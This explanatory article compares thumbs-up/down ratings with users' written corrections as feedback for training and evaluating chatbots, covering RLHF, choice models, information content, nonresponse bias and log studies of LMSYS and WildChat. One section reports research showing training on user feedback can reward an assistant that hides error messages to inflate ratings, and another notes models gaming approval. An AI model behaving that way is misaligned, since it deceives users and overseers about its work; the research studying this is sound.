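# Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings versus Volunteered Corrections as Feedback for Chatbots

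## What binary ratings and volunteered corrections are

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system that learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Its developer then trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly using people's opinions of its answers. Some of these opinions come from users. A user can give a binary rating by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer. A user can also give a volunteered correction by writing back, without being asked, to say what was wrong with the answer or how to fix it.

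Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a 100-word summary of the Treaty of Münster, and it returns 300 words that date the treaty to 1658 instead of 1648. If the user clicks thumbs-down, the log records only the request, the answer and the rating, so the developer cannot tell whether the user objected to the date, the length or the tone. If the user instead writes "It was 1648, and I asked for 100 words", the developer knows what both errors are and how to fix them, and can check any new summary for them.

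The written message also has drawbacks. Someone, or more often another language model, has to find it among all the other messages and work out what it refers to. The user may be wrong about the date, or may complain about the length and never notice the date. A developer can add up millions of clicks without reading anything. How often users click or write corrections varies widely between collections of logs.

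### Three distinctions that often run together

Binary and verbal feedback differ in form, but words don't always carry more information than a click. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to write simulated user messages at three levels of detail. In the treaty case, these would be "It was 1648", "I think the year is wrong" and "Wrong". The paper labels the last level "binary" although the simulated user types it. That label is fair because a developer learns about as much from such a message as from a thumbs-down.

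Feedback is elicited when someone asks the user for it and volunteered when the user offers it unasked. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) provides a clear case of elicited feedback. The researchers stopped the conversation after every turn and had people fill in a form that asked whether the answer was satisfactory, what was wrong with it if not, and which of several listed causes applied. Depending on the cause, people then supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote an improved answer. Much of what they wrote would look like a volunteered correction, but they wrote it because the form required it, about answers that the researchers had chosen.

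Thumbs buttons are hard to classify as either elicited or volunteered feedback. They invite a rating, but nobody has to press them, and Microsoft's design pattern for collecting user feedback describes the user as the one who initiates the rating. A pop-up that asks "Was this helpful?" and waits for a click elicits a binary rating, while optional thumbs under each answer barely do, if at all. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveys 141 papers to classify types of feedback, explains why this difference matters for interpreting ratings. Developers know how the system selects the answers it asks people to judge, but they can only guess how users choose which answers to rate on their own. An optional thumb therefore probably marks an answer that the user found very good or very bad.

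The terms "explicit" and "implicit" cause the most confusion, because researchers apply both to the same messages. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, count both ratings and corrections as explicit, and reserve "implicit" for what a system picks up passively from behaviour, such as clicks on results, skipped items and time spent on a page. The labelling scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also puts written praise and criticism under "explicit". By contrast, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call users' written complaints "implicit feedback", even though they borrow their categories from earlier researchers who called the same kind of message explicit.

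Some researchers reserve "explicit" for feedback given through a dedicated channel such as a button or a form, which excludes a complaint typed into the chat. Metz and colleagues classify feedback by whether a program can use the raw signal as it stands. A thumbs-down is already a value of "bad", but natural language needs a further model to turn it into a value, so they class it as implicit however blunt the wording. Microsoft defines explicit feedback as information that the user gives on purpose to improve the system. By that definition, "It was 1648, and I asked for 100 words" is arguably implicit too, despite its explicit wording, because the user most likely wanted a better summary and wasn't thinking of helping the developer. Because these definitions differ, a reader should check what a paper counts as "implicit feedback" before drawing any conclusion from it.

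### Five kinds of feedback in conversation logs

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to some part of the chatbot's last answer. It divides feedback into five classes, four negative and one positive. Researchers who look for feedback in stored conversations mostly use this classification.

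| Class | Example from the published scheme | In the treaty exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | "Please summarise the Treaty of Münster in 100 words." |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | "It was 1648, and I asked for 100 words." |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | "That year is wrong." |
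| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | "Was it really 1658?" |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | "Great, that's what I needed." |

The negative classes come from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people respond to errors in older dialogue collections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added a class for praise and dropped one for users who ignore an error and carry on, because carrying on is informative only if the researcher already knows that the answer was wrong.

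Only the second row of the table is clearly a volunteered correction. "That year is wrong" also qualifies because the user names the fault, but a bare "That's incorrect" is closer to a written thumbs-down. A user who rephrases a request doesn't judge the answer, so a reader needs the earlier request to see that anything went wrong. Log studies usually count several of these classes together, so a figure for "feedback" is nearly always larger than the figure for corrections.

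The categories help when a language model searches for feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed them and asked the model to mark any text that was informative about the user's satisfaction. It marked 693 passages, and none matched the feedback a human reader had found. Some were the user's opening request, which comes before there is any answer to judge.

Human readers agree on the classes fairly well. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for whether a message contains feedback at all; when both readers said it did, they chose the same class 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues report 0.70 for that yes-or-no question and 0.60 for the finer classes. Only 5 of the 443 messages they labelled fell into two classes at once. When negative classes overlapped, they kept the most informative one,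 ranking corrections first.

Clarification has the least settled definition of the classes. In the 2024 scheme, it means that the user asks for something the answer should have contained. By 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues were describing it as doubt, or a request that the chatbot verify its answer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* uses the term for a user who did not understand the answer and wants it put differently. It has a separate tag for a user who *gives* clarification, for instance to clear up the chatbot's misunderstanding. Many messages under that tag would probably count as corrections in the five-part scheme.

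### Corrections, new wishes and standing instructions

A correction is feedback on an answer the chatbot has already given. Sharma and colleagues distinguish such feedback from a prompt, which tries to steer an answer before it exists. "I asked for 100 words" is a correction because the request contained the limit and the answer went over it. If the user had never mentioned length, "Make it shorter" would be a new request, and the first summary's length would not have been a mistake. "Always keep summaries under 100 words" is a standing instruction for future answers. If a developer treated it as a correction, the chatbot would be penalized for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

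Metz and colleagues draw a similar distinction based on intent. In their example, the owner of a household robot can evaluate ("I did not like how you cleaned that"), instruct ("use a different cleaner") or describe a general rule for treating wooden surfaces of that type. People often do two of these at once.

The five-part scheme does not separate feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question from feedback that only suits one person's taste or situation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this when they read through their own extracted examples. One user had asked for a pasta recipe and afterwards said that it should be vegan, and the scheme classed the message as an error with a correction. The message is useful for answering that user, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers therefore had a second model judge whether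 each piece of negative feedback was general, as when it pointed out a factual error or a missing step, or personal. The model classed 47.9% as general, and a human who checked 165 of its verdicts accepted 86.1% of them. The exact percentage depends on instructions that count tone and length as matters of taste, but it suggests that about half of the negative feedback in logs is of doubtful use for training a model that serves everyone.

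Some messages can't be reliably classified as feedback. Liu and colleagues exclude new tasks and ordinary follow-up questions from feedback, yet their leading example is a user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" They read it as a sign that the first plot fell short. It could equally be a new request from someone who was happy with the plot and then thought of an improvement. The log doesn't record what the user originally expected, so it may not show which reading is right.

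### How feedback trains a model, and how it measures one

The best-known way to train a model on opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the system to imitate. The rest ran as follows:

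1. The model produces several answers to the same request.
2. The contractors rank the answers from best to worst.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes in any answer and puts out a number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably like.
4. The original model answers many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

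The reward model is needed because people cannot label answers fast enough for the last step, which for InstructGPT used 31,000 requests with no human labels on the answers. In the treaty example, a contractor would rank a correct 100-word summary above the 300-word one without giving a reason. From tens of thousands of such rankings, the reward model learns what the preferred answers have in common, which may include things nobody meant to reward.

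RLHF is now only one part of this later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author still updates, places it beside two other methods: imitation of good example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Human preference is now used mainly for style and the subtler qualities that no program can verify.

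Binary ratings fit into this process with small changes. Users rate one answer at a time instead of comparing answers, so the developer trains the reward model to predict the rating, or uses a method such as KTO that learns directly from good and bad labels. Volunteered corrections take more processing. Liu and colleagues distinguish the polarity of a message from its content. A developer who uses only polarity reduces "It was 1648, and I asked for 100 words" to the label "bad". To use the content, the developer can have a model rewrite the summary with the right year and length, then train the chatbot to produce that version from the original request.

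Either signal can also be used to measure quality without training the chatbot. Microsoft says feedback can help a team decide whether a system is fit to release, and that the system can also learn from it. As a measure, the thumbs-down on the treaty summary adds one to a count of dissatisfied users. The correction can become a test item, which the next version passes if it gives 1648 and stays near 100 words.

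Using the same signal to train and evaluate a chatbot makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot has improved. If a developer trains a model to earn thumbs-up, the share of thumbs-up should rise, but this is weak evidence that the answers got better, since the model may have found an easier way to please users. Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of this problem because contractors' judgments both trained InstructGPT and graded it. They had it graded on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training, and they also brought in contractors who had supplied no training labels. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had supplied labels. That answers the worry that the model had merely learned the habits of a few individuals, but not whether hired contractors in general want what users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted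 the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers.

This gap is one reason why developers want feedback from users as well as from paid annotators. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences that people express at work, under a client's instructions, carry over to the people who use the product. The person who wanted the treaty summary knows what it was for, while an annotator has to guess. Cost is another reason. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for preference data, delivered weekly over about six weeks, and expects much of the early batches to be discarded. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that a fixed set of labels becomes outdated as models improve and people find new uses for them, whereas users keep producing new conversations. Developers can also have one model judge another's answers, which is far cheaper than hiring people. Even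 so, according to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

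## Theory: what each signal can tell a learning system

A developer sees only what a user clicked or wrote, and has to infer how well the answer served them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe this inference in a way that covers many kinds of feedback. They had robots in mind, but their account also applies to chatbots and makes the difference between a rating and a correction precise.

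### Feedback as a choice

The account supposes that each person attaches a reward to every possible answer, a number that is higher the better the answer suits them. The learning system doesn't know these numbers. A person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, and is more likely to pick an option that stands for a better answer:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The symbols mean:

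- C is the choice set: everything the person could have done.
- c is the option they chose.
- r is the hidden reward.
- ψ is the grounding function, which translates an option into an answer. The formula needs it because rewards belong to answers, and a thumbs-down is not an answer. If an option stands for several answers, the formula uses their average reward.
- β is how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they pick at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time.
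- P(c | r, C) is the probability that a person with reward r picks c.

The system then infers the person's reward from the choice. It starts with an estimated probability for each possible reward, multiplies each estimate by the probability that a person with that reward would have made that choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For a binary rating, C has two members. A thumbs-up stands for the answer the chatbot gave. Jeon and colleagues let a thumbs-down stand for the answer the person expected, because earlier experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. Suppose the faulty treaty summary is worth 0 to the user and the summary they expected is worth 1. The formula gives a 73% chance of a thumbs-down with β = 1 and a 95% chance with β = 3. A user who expected an even worse summary would probably click thumbs-up on the same text. The log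 doesn't record what the user expected, so the system learns only that something unspecified would have been better.

For a written correction, C contains every message the user might have sent. "It was 1648" stands for all summaries that give that year, and adding "and I asked for 100 words" narrows them to the short ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as a number attached to an unchanged piece of behaviour, and a correction as the behaviour plus a change to it.

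A system that treats feedback as a choice can also learn something from what the user left out. A user who writes only "It was 1648" could have complained about the answer's length too, so the system has some evidence that the length bothered them less than the wrong date. The evidence is weak because the user may have left out the second complaint to save typing.

This account depends on knowing which options a person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may get these wrong when it can't see them. A chatbot user can press either thumb, write a message or, most easily, do nothing. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off. The robot learned more about what the person wanted when it also considered the option not taken. But when the simulated person chose between the two at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice went badly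 wrong. A developer who treats a thumbs-down as a considered decision not to write a correction runs the same risk, because the user may have been in a hurry.

### How many bits each signal carries

Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A binary rating therefore carries at most one bit on average, and less when the outcome is easier to predict. If a share p of ratings are positive, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This comes to 0.81 bits when 75% of ratings are positive, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.14 bits at 98%. The rarer rating carries more information than the common one. At 90% positive, each thumbs-down supplies about 3.3 bits and each thumbs-up about 0.15.

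Those 3.3 bits are about whether the answer failed. Suppose the developer already knows that it failed and that 16 faults are equally likely causes. A message that names the right fault supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A thumbs-down gives no further information about which fault it was, because any of the 16 would have produced one.

A correction supplies the full four bits only if the developer reads it correctly. If the software that reads corrections identifies the right fault 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random, a correction supplies about 2.5 bits. At 50% accuracy it supplies about one bit, provided that the developer knows how often the software errs and accounts for it.

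Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *STRIDE* about training models to reason. A single score reduces a long chain of reasoning to one number, so quite different mistakes can receive the same score. They also note that their training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. In the treaty example, if all of a model's summaries give the year as 1658 and all earn a thumbs-down, the ratings don't favour any of them, but a comment that gives the correct year would still help.

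*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much faster a system can learn from comments in an idealized task, where a learner must find a hidden sequence of L steps with S possibilities at each step. Its measure of difficulty is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each could still reveal something that earlier feedback had left open. The last column below gives an example with five steps and ten possibilities per step. The example shows only the scale, since the theory gives growth rates and not exact counts.

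| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | constant | 1 |

A binary rating belongs in the top row, "That year is wrong" fits roughly in the second, and "It was 1648" belongs in the third. Saying where the mistake is gives the largest saving, even without a fix.

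Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if feedback lets a learner tell apart any two goals that would reward answers differently, learning from it is no harder than learning from the reward itself. Their guarantees assume that the learner can work out how good an answer would be under any guess about the goal, and can judge whether a comment fits that guess. They also assume that the comments are unbiased, which means that they may contain noise, but on average the true goal must fit them at least as well as any other. Comments can meet these assumptions and still be useless. Random text, for example, fits every possible goal equally well, so it can pass as unbiased even though it carries no information.

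The reduction from 100,000 to 5 overstates what a chatbot developer could gain. It assumes that an answer earns no credit unless every step is right, and that the learner starts with no idea which steps are likely. A trained chatbot already gets most of a treaty summary right. The idealized learner also attempts the same problem repeatedly, whereas a developer usually gets one message from each user, each about a different question.

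### Which part of the answer was at fault

Suppose the faulty summary also says, correctly, that the treaty was between Spain and the Dutch Republic. Training on the thumbs-down alone makes the whole summary less likely, including that correct sentence. This is the credit assignment problem, and a correction largely solves it for this answer by pointing to the year and the length.

Ratings can solve it too, but only across many answers. Researchers who use the choice formula often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does. In the treaty case, one weight might stand for a correct date and another for a suitable length. A thumbs-down on a summary with both faults is consistent with almost any pair of weights. With thousands of ratings, a developer can compare summaries that have one fault with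 summaries that have the other, and estimate how much each fault lowers the reward. This works only if the answers vary. If every summary is 300 words long, the developer can't tell from any number of ratings that users dislike the length.

A chatbot could take a middle course between ratings and written corrections by letting users click on the sentence they object to. This resembles Jeon and colleagues' idea of asking a person to pick the best segment of a robot's path. If a 16-sentence answer had one fault, equally likely to be in any sentence, the click would provide four bits of information about where the fault is, and nobody would have to interpret any prose.

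Even a precise correction may not locate the cause of an error. The model may have written 1658 because it confused Münster with the Treaty of Roskilde, which does date from that year, and other sentences may then be wrong too. When a second model, acting as critic, flags a step, Zhang and colleagues restart the reasoning at that step and at every step before it, because an earlier choice may have caused the failure or the critic may have flagged the wrong place. They then reward only the new attempts that reach the right final answer, so a false criticism wastes computation but doesn't teach the model to give wrong answers. This safeguard requires an answer key, which exists for mathematics problems but not for much of what chatbot users correct.

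### Who gives ratings: a worked example

Users choose whether to give feedback, which the argument so far has not accounted for. Their choice depends on how satisfied they are, and this produces nonresponse bias. In an invented example, two models each give 1,000 answers, and users rate 2% of the answers they think are good and 6% of those they think are bad.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
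| Good answers | 900 | 700 |
| Failures that users notice | 100 | 50 |
| Failures that users believe | 0 | 250 |
| Thumbs-up | 18 | 19 |
| Thumbs-down | 6 | 3 |
| Approval among ratings | 75% | 86% |
| Approval if everyone rated | 90% | 95% |
| Answers that are really good | 90% | 70% |

Model C gives three times as many bad answers as model B but gets the higher score, because users mistake 250 of its bad answers for good ones. C would score higher even if every user rated every answer, with 95% to B's 90%. Nonresponse bias therefore doesn't cause the reversal, but it lowers both scores, to 86% for C and 75% for B, because unhappy users are more likely to click.

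Nonresponse bias can reverse the ranking of two models even when users judge every answer correctly, if users' rating habits differ between the models. A hypothetical model D gives 850 good answers and 150 bad ones, and users notice every bad one. Clicking thumbs-down on D opens a tedious form, so users rate only 2% of its bad answers. D receives 17 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 85%, which is ten points higher than model B's even though B is the better model.

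A developer cannot correct for this from the counts alone, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*. The developer has two numbers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate for good answers and the response rate for bad ones. Model B's 18 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down could come from a model with 75% good answers whose users rate 2.4% of everything, or from one with 50% good answers whose users rate 3.6% of the good ones and 1.2% of the bad ones. Without any assumption about the silent users, anywhere from 1.8% to 99.4% of B's answers could have satisfied people.

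Morandi and Viswanathan tested several ways to correct for uneven response rates on a public collection of answers, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for the truth. About 62% of the answers counted as good. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and 26% of the resulting ratings were thumbs-up. Methods that used no outside knowledge of response rates missed the 62% figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. A method that started from rough expectations about those rates estimated 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%.

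This is an improvement, but the expectations were close to the simulation's rates. A developer with worse expectations would get a less accurate estimate. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5. Their simulated users also never mistook a bad answer for a good one, so the method does not solve the problem with model C.

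More ratings don't remove the bias either. If model B gave a million answers and collected 24,000 ratings at the same rates, approval would still be 75% and the error still 15 points. A random sample of four answers, with every user's verdict known, would typically be about as far off. *Missing data as data* gives a general formula for this "effective sample size", which depends on the share of people who respond and on how strongly responding correlates with their opinion. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* shows the effect in real data by comparing two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with official records. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37% on average, and the other, a designed survey of about 2,700, by 14%.

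Unlike a pollster, a developer still has the conversation when a user leaves no rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes having a language model score every transcript and using those scores to help make up for the missing ratings, even if the scores are biased. The method requires that, among users with the same real opinion and the same other recorded facts, the model's score doesn't help predict who responded. That may fail if, for instance, long conversations get higher scores from the model but also tire users so that fewer respond, and the developer hasn't accounted for length.

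### Errors that users believe

Model C's 250 believed failures are a different problem, because here the user is mistaken about the answer itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who see only part of what a system did and judge it by what they believe happened. It mentions users who rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the web pages the answers drew on. The paper uses the same choice formula as Jeon and colleagues, except that each option stands for what the person believes rather than what is true.

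In their main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees a clean log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted that part of the job. If the user is not suspicious enough, hiding the failure gets better feedback than leaving it visible, so training reinforces it.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training finds the behaviour that gets the best feedback, and that behaviour isn't the best one, then it must differ from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways. It may lead users to overrate the results more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may give up something of value to make good work visible, which the paper calls overjustification, as when an assistant prints long logs that the user would prefer not to read. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the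 user.

Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer could allow for users' limited view. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what users believe, the developer sometimes can't work out what they want. If two outcomes look identical to users, the developer can learn from their feedback only the average value they place on the two, weighted by how likely each seems. This ambiguity remained in the software example but disappeared in the one with long logs. The results apply to simplified situations and to people who choose consistently by the formula, which real people do not. Lang and colleagues regard that assumption as generous and expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice.

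The proofs concern comparisons between pairs of outcomes, but the argument applies equally to written corrections. A user who believes that the treaty dates from 1658 has no reason to write "It was 1648". If every user of model C wrote a perfect correction whenever they saw a fault, the developer would receive 50 corrections and still know nothing about the other 250 failures. The user may discover the error later and return to say that a teacher marked the date wrong. Unlike a thumb rating, a written message can report that discovery, but only after the user has stopped believing the error.

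### Testing corrections by the same standard

Nonresponse bias also affects corrections, and it can distort which faults a developer hears about. Suppose wrong dates and an unsuitable tone each spoil 1,000 answers, and users correct 10% of the wrong dates but only 1% of the tone problems, because tone is harder to put into words. The developer receives 100 corrections about dates and 10 about tone, and may conclude that dates are the bigger problem. These numbers are also invented, but any difference in how easily people can describe faults would have this effect.

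A correction can also be wrong. A user who misremembers the treaty may answer a correct summary with "It was 1658". Training on that message teaches the model a specific falsehood, whereas training on a thumbs-down from the same user would make a good answer less likely without favoring any particular error. Occasional mistakes of this kind may cancel out over many users. A popular misconception won't, and it violates the assumption of unbiased feedback on which the guarantees of Xu and colleagues depend.

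A correction may also express only a personal taste, like the request for a vegan pasta recipe, because r in the choice formula is specific to one person. Ratings have the same defect, but it is harder to spot because a thumbs-down from a disappointed vegan looks like any other. A developer reading a written correction may recognize the preference and set it aside.

A system must interpret a written correction before it can learn from it. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019) describes a system that translated questions into formal database queries. The system described its interpretation to the user, who could object with something like "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". To learn from such replies, the researchers had to train a second translator, which took in both the question and the objection and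 produced a repaired query. They trained the two translators together to produce matching queries. The second translator could match the first by ignoring the user's objection, so the researchers also needed some examples with correct queries supplied by hand.

Current language models can interpret such an objection without special training, so this part of the work is far easier than it was in 2019. They still can't determine what the user left unsaid, such as whether "Make it shorter" is a complaint about the answer or a new request.

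### What many cheap ratings can do

A click takes a moment and has the same form in every language and on every topic, so developers can count clicks without making errors of interpretation. A large number of ratings can also make up for the lack of detail in each one. Model B's 24 ratings contain at most 19 bits, slightly less than five correctly read corrections in the 16-fault example. If users click much more often than they write, the ratings may contain more information in total. However, that information is about how often answers fail, and a developer can know this very precisely without knowing what to fix.

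Many unreliable ratings can also produce a reliable verdict. If each rater judges an answer correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority among 25 raters is right about 98% of the time. Chatbot users rarely see the same answer as 24 others, but a reward model can pool ratings of similar answers.

This works only if users make their errors independently. If 70% of users share the belief that the treaty dates from 1658, the same arithmetic gives a 98% chance that a majority of 25 raters will approve the wrong date. More ratings would only make the developer more confident in that date.

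The best use of ratings may be to follow one product over time. Even a biased score should rise when a model improves, provided that users' habits stay the same. Suppose a new version of model B gives 950 good answers and 50 failures that users notice. It earns 19 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, so approval rises from 75% to 86%. But model C, which makes 250 convincing errors, earns the same ratings and also has 50 failures that users notice and could write about. To distinguish the two models, the developer needs someone to check the answers.

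## Conversation logs: how often users rate and correct, and when

Published figures for written feedback range from under 4% of conversations to more than half of the messages late in a conversation, mostly because researchers count different things in different samples. Some of the conflicting figures come from the same logs.

Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models and compare their answers. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. Liu and colleagues say that LMSYS has more odd test questions, while WildChat has longer conversations that are closer to everyday use.

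The studies of these collections count what users wrote, not thumbs clicks, and the rates below can't be converted into click rates. Two thirds of LMSYS conversations end after the chatbot's first answer, so they can't contain written feedback on an answer, but the user could still have clicked a thumb. The 2% and 6% response rates in the earlier worked example were invented, and these studies can't show whether they are realistic.

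### How many conversations contain feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues arrived by hand at their widely quoted figure that about 30% of conversations contain feedback. One of them read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with at least two user messages and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, which is closer to 35%.

Those 77 conversations contained 101 pieces of feedback:

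- 37 rephrased the request.
- 24 asked for clarification.
- 18 pointed out an error and said how to fix it.
- 13 pointed out an error without a fix.
- 9 were praise.

Although feedback was common in this sample, corrections that included a fix appeared in at most 18 of the 223 conversations, or 8%. Only a third of all LMSYS conversations have a second user message, so the share of all conversations with such a correction is probably below 3%.

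In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat for written feedback. GPT-4 compared each user message with nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or following the chatbot's advice, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. In an earlier project, GPT-4 had drawn up nearly the same signs from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Binary ratings therefore helped define what the search counted as written feedback.

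The search covered 148,715 conversations with more than one user message. It found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. Shi and colleagues add these together and report that 12.8% of the conversations contain feedback. That sum counts a conversation twice if it contains both signs, so the share is between 9.1% and 12.8%.

The figure of under 4% also comes from this project. Citing *WildFeedback*, Sharma and colleagues report feedback in only 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. The 1.02 million appears to include conversations in which the user sent only one message, which alone would lower the percentage a great deal. But 38,992 is also about twice the number of conversations that Shi and colleagues list as containing feedback, so the two counts probably used different versions of the data or different definitions.

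### How many messages contain feedback

Liu and colleagues counted messages instead of conversations. They labelled the user messages after the first one in 108 conversations, and found feedback in these proportions:

| User message | LMSYS (74 conversations) | WildChat (34 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
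| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These rows add up to 72% of follow-up messages in LMSYS and 92% in WildChat, but the paper gives totals of 227 and 206 labelled messages, larger than the sums of the rows. If the messages missing from the rows contained no feedback, the shares would fall to 47% and 80%.

The LMSYS column can't show how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues took the LMSYS conversations from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The original sample also had 146 conversations without feedback. Including them lowers the share of second messages that contain feedback from 58% to about 20%.

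The two teams interpreted the conversations they both studied in nearly the same way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 conversations, and Liu and colleagues found 106 messages with feedback in 74 of them. So for LMSYS, the apparent conflict between "30% of conversations" and "more than half of later messages" comes almost entirely from which conversations each team sampled and whether it counted conversations or messages.

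The rate of feedback per conversation can be much higher than the rate per message, because a long conversation offers more chances for feedback. If every follow-up message had a 20% chance of containing feedback, 20% of conversations with one follow-up would contain some, but 67% of those with five would. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that conversations with feedback had 5.5 turns on average, compared with 2 for all LMSYS conversations. Some of that difference arises because a conversation needs a follow-up message to contain feedback, and because complaining makes a conversation longer.

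Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, which makes that column more informative. But there are only 34 conversations, and nearly half of the counted messages are the fifth or later in a conversation, so a few long conversations strongly affect the results. People tend to stop writing once they have what they want, so the fifth message is likely to come from someone who is still trying to get something fixed. The high share of feedback at that point therefore doesn't show that the answers got worse.

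The next table puts the main chatbot figures side by side. Every conversation in it has at least two user messages.

| Conversations | Share with feedback | Unit | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 223 | 35% | Conversation | A member of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' team |
| LMSYS, 74 already known to contain feedback | 47–72% | Follow-up message | Liu and colleagues |
| WildChat, first 1,000 | 49% | Conversation | Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector |
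| WildChat, 148,715 | 9–13% | Conversation | GPT-4, for Shi and colleagues |
| WildChat, 148,715 | At most 6% | Message | GPT-4, for Shi and colleagues |
| WildChat, 34 chosen at random | 80–92% | Follow-up message | Liu and colleagues |

The gap between the last two rows is the hardest to explain, since both count messages from the same collection. Shi and colleagues' total probably includes opening messages, which can't contain feedback, and Liu and colleagues' sample has many late messages, but these differences are too small to explain a gap between 6% and 80%. Most of it must come from how each team defined feedback and from feedback that GPT-4 missed.

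### How accurate the detectors are

People read only the small samples in that table. A language model identified the feedback in the larger ones, and its mistakes can make those counts too high or too low.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an open model, Mixtral, to detect feedback and tested it on the conversations they had read. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the human reader had found. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that are right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real feedback that it found) was about 58%. It put only 38 of the 58 matching passages in the right class, and it never used the class for errors pointed out without a correction.

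They then ran the detector on all 334,319 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message. It found feedback in 115,312 of them, or 34.5%, almost the same share as in the hand-read sample. More than half of the passages it flagged in the test were wrong by the human reader's standard, so the match doesn't strongly confirm the estimate. The shares are close in good part because false alarms made up for missed feedback.

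Some of the false alarms are debatable, and a better detector wouldn't settle whether they are errors. One user wanted to know how the chatbot worked, got a general explanation and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question.

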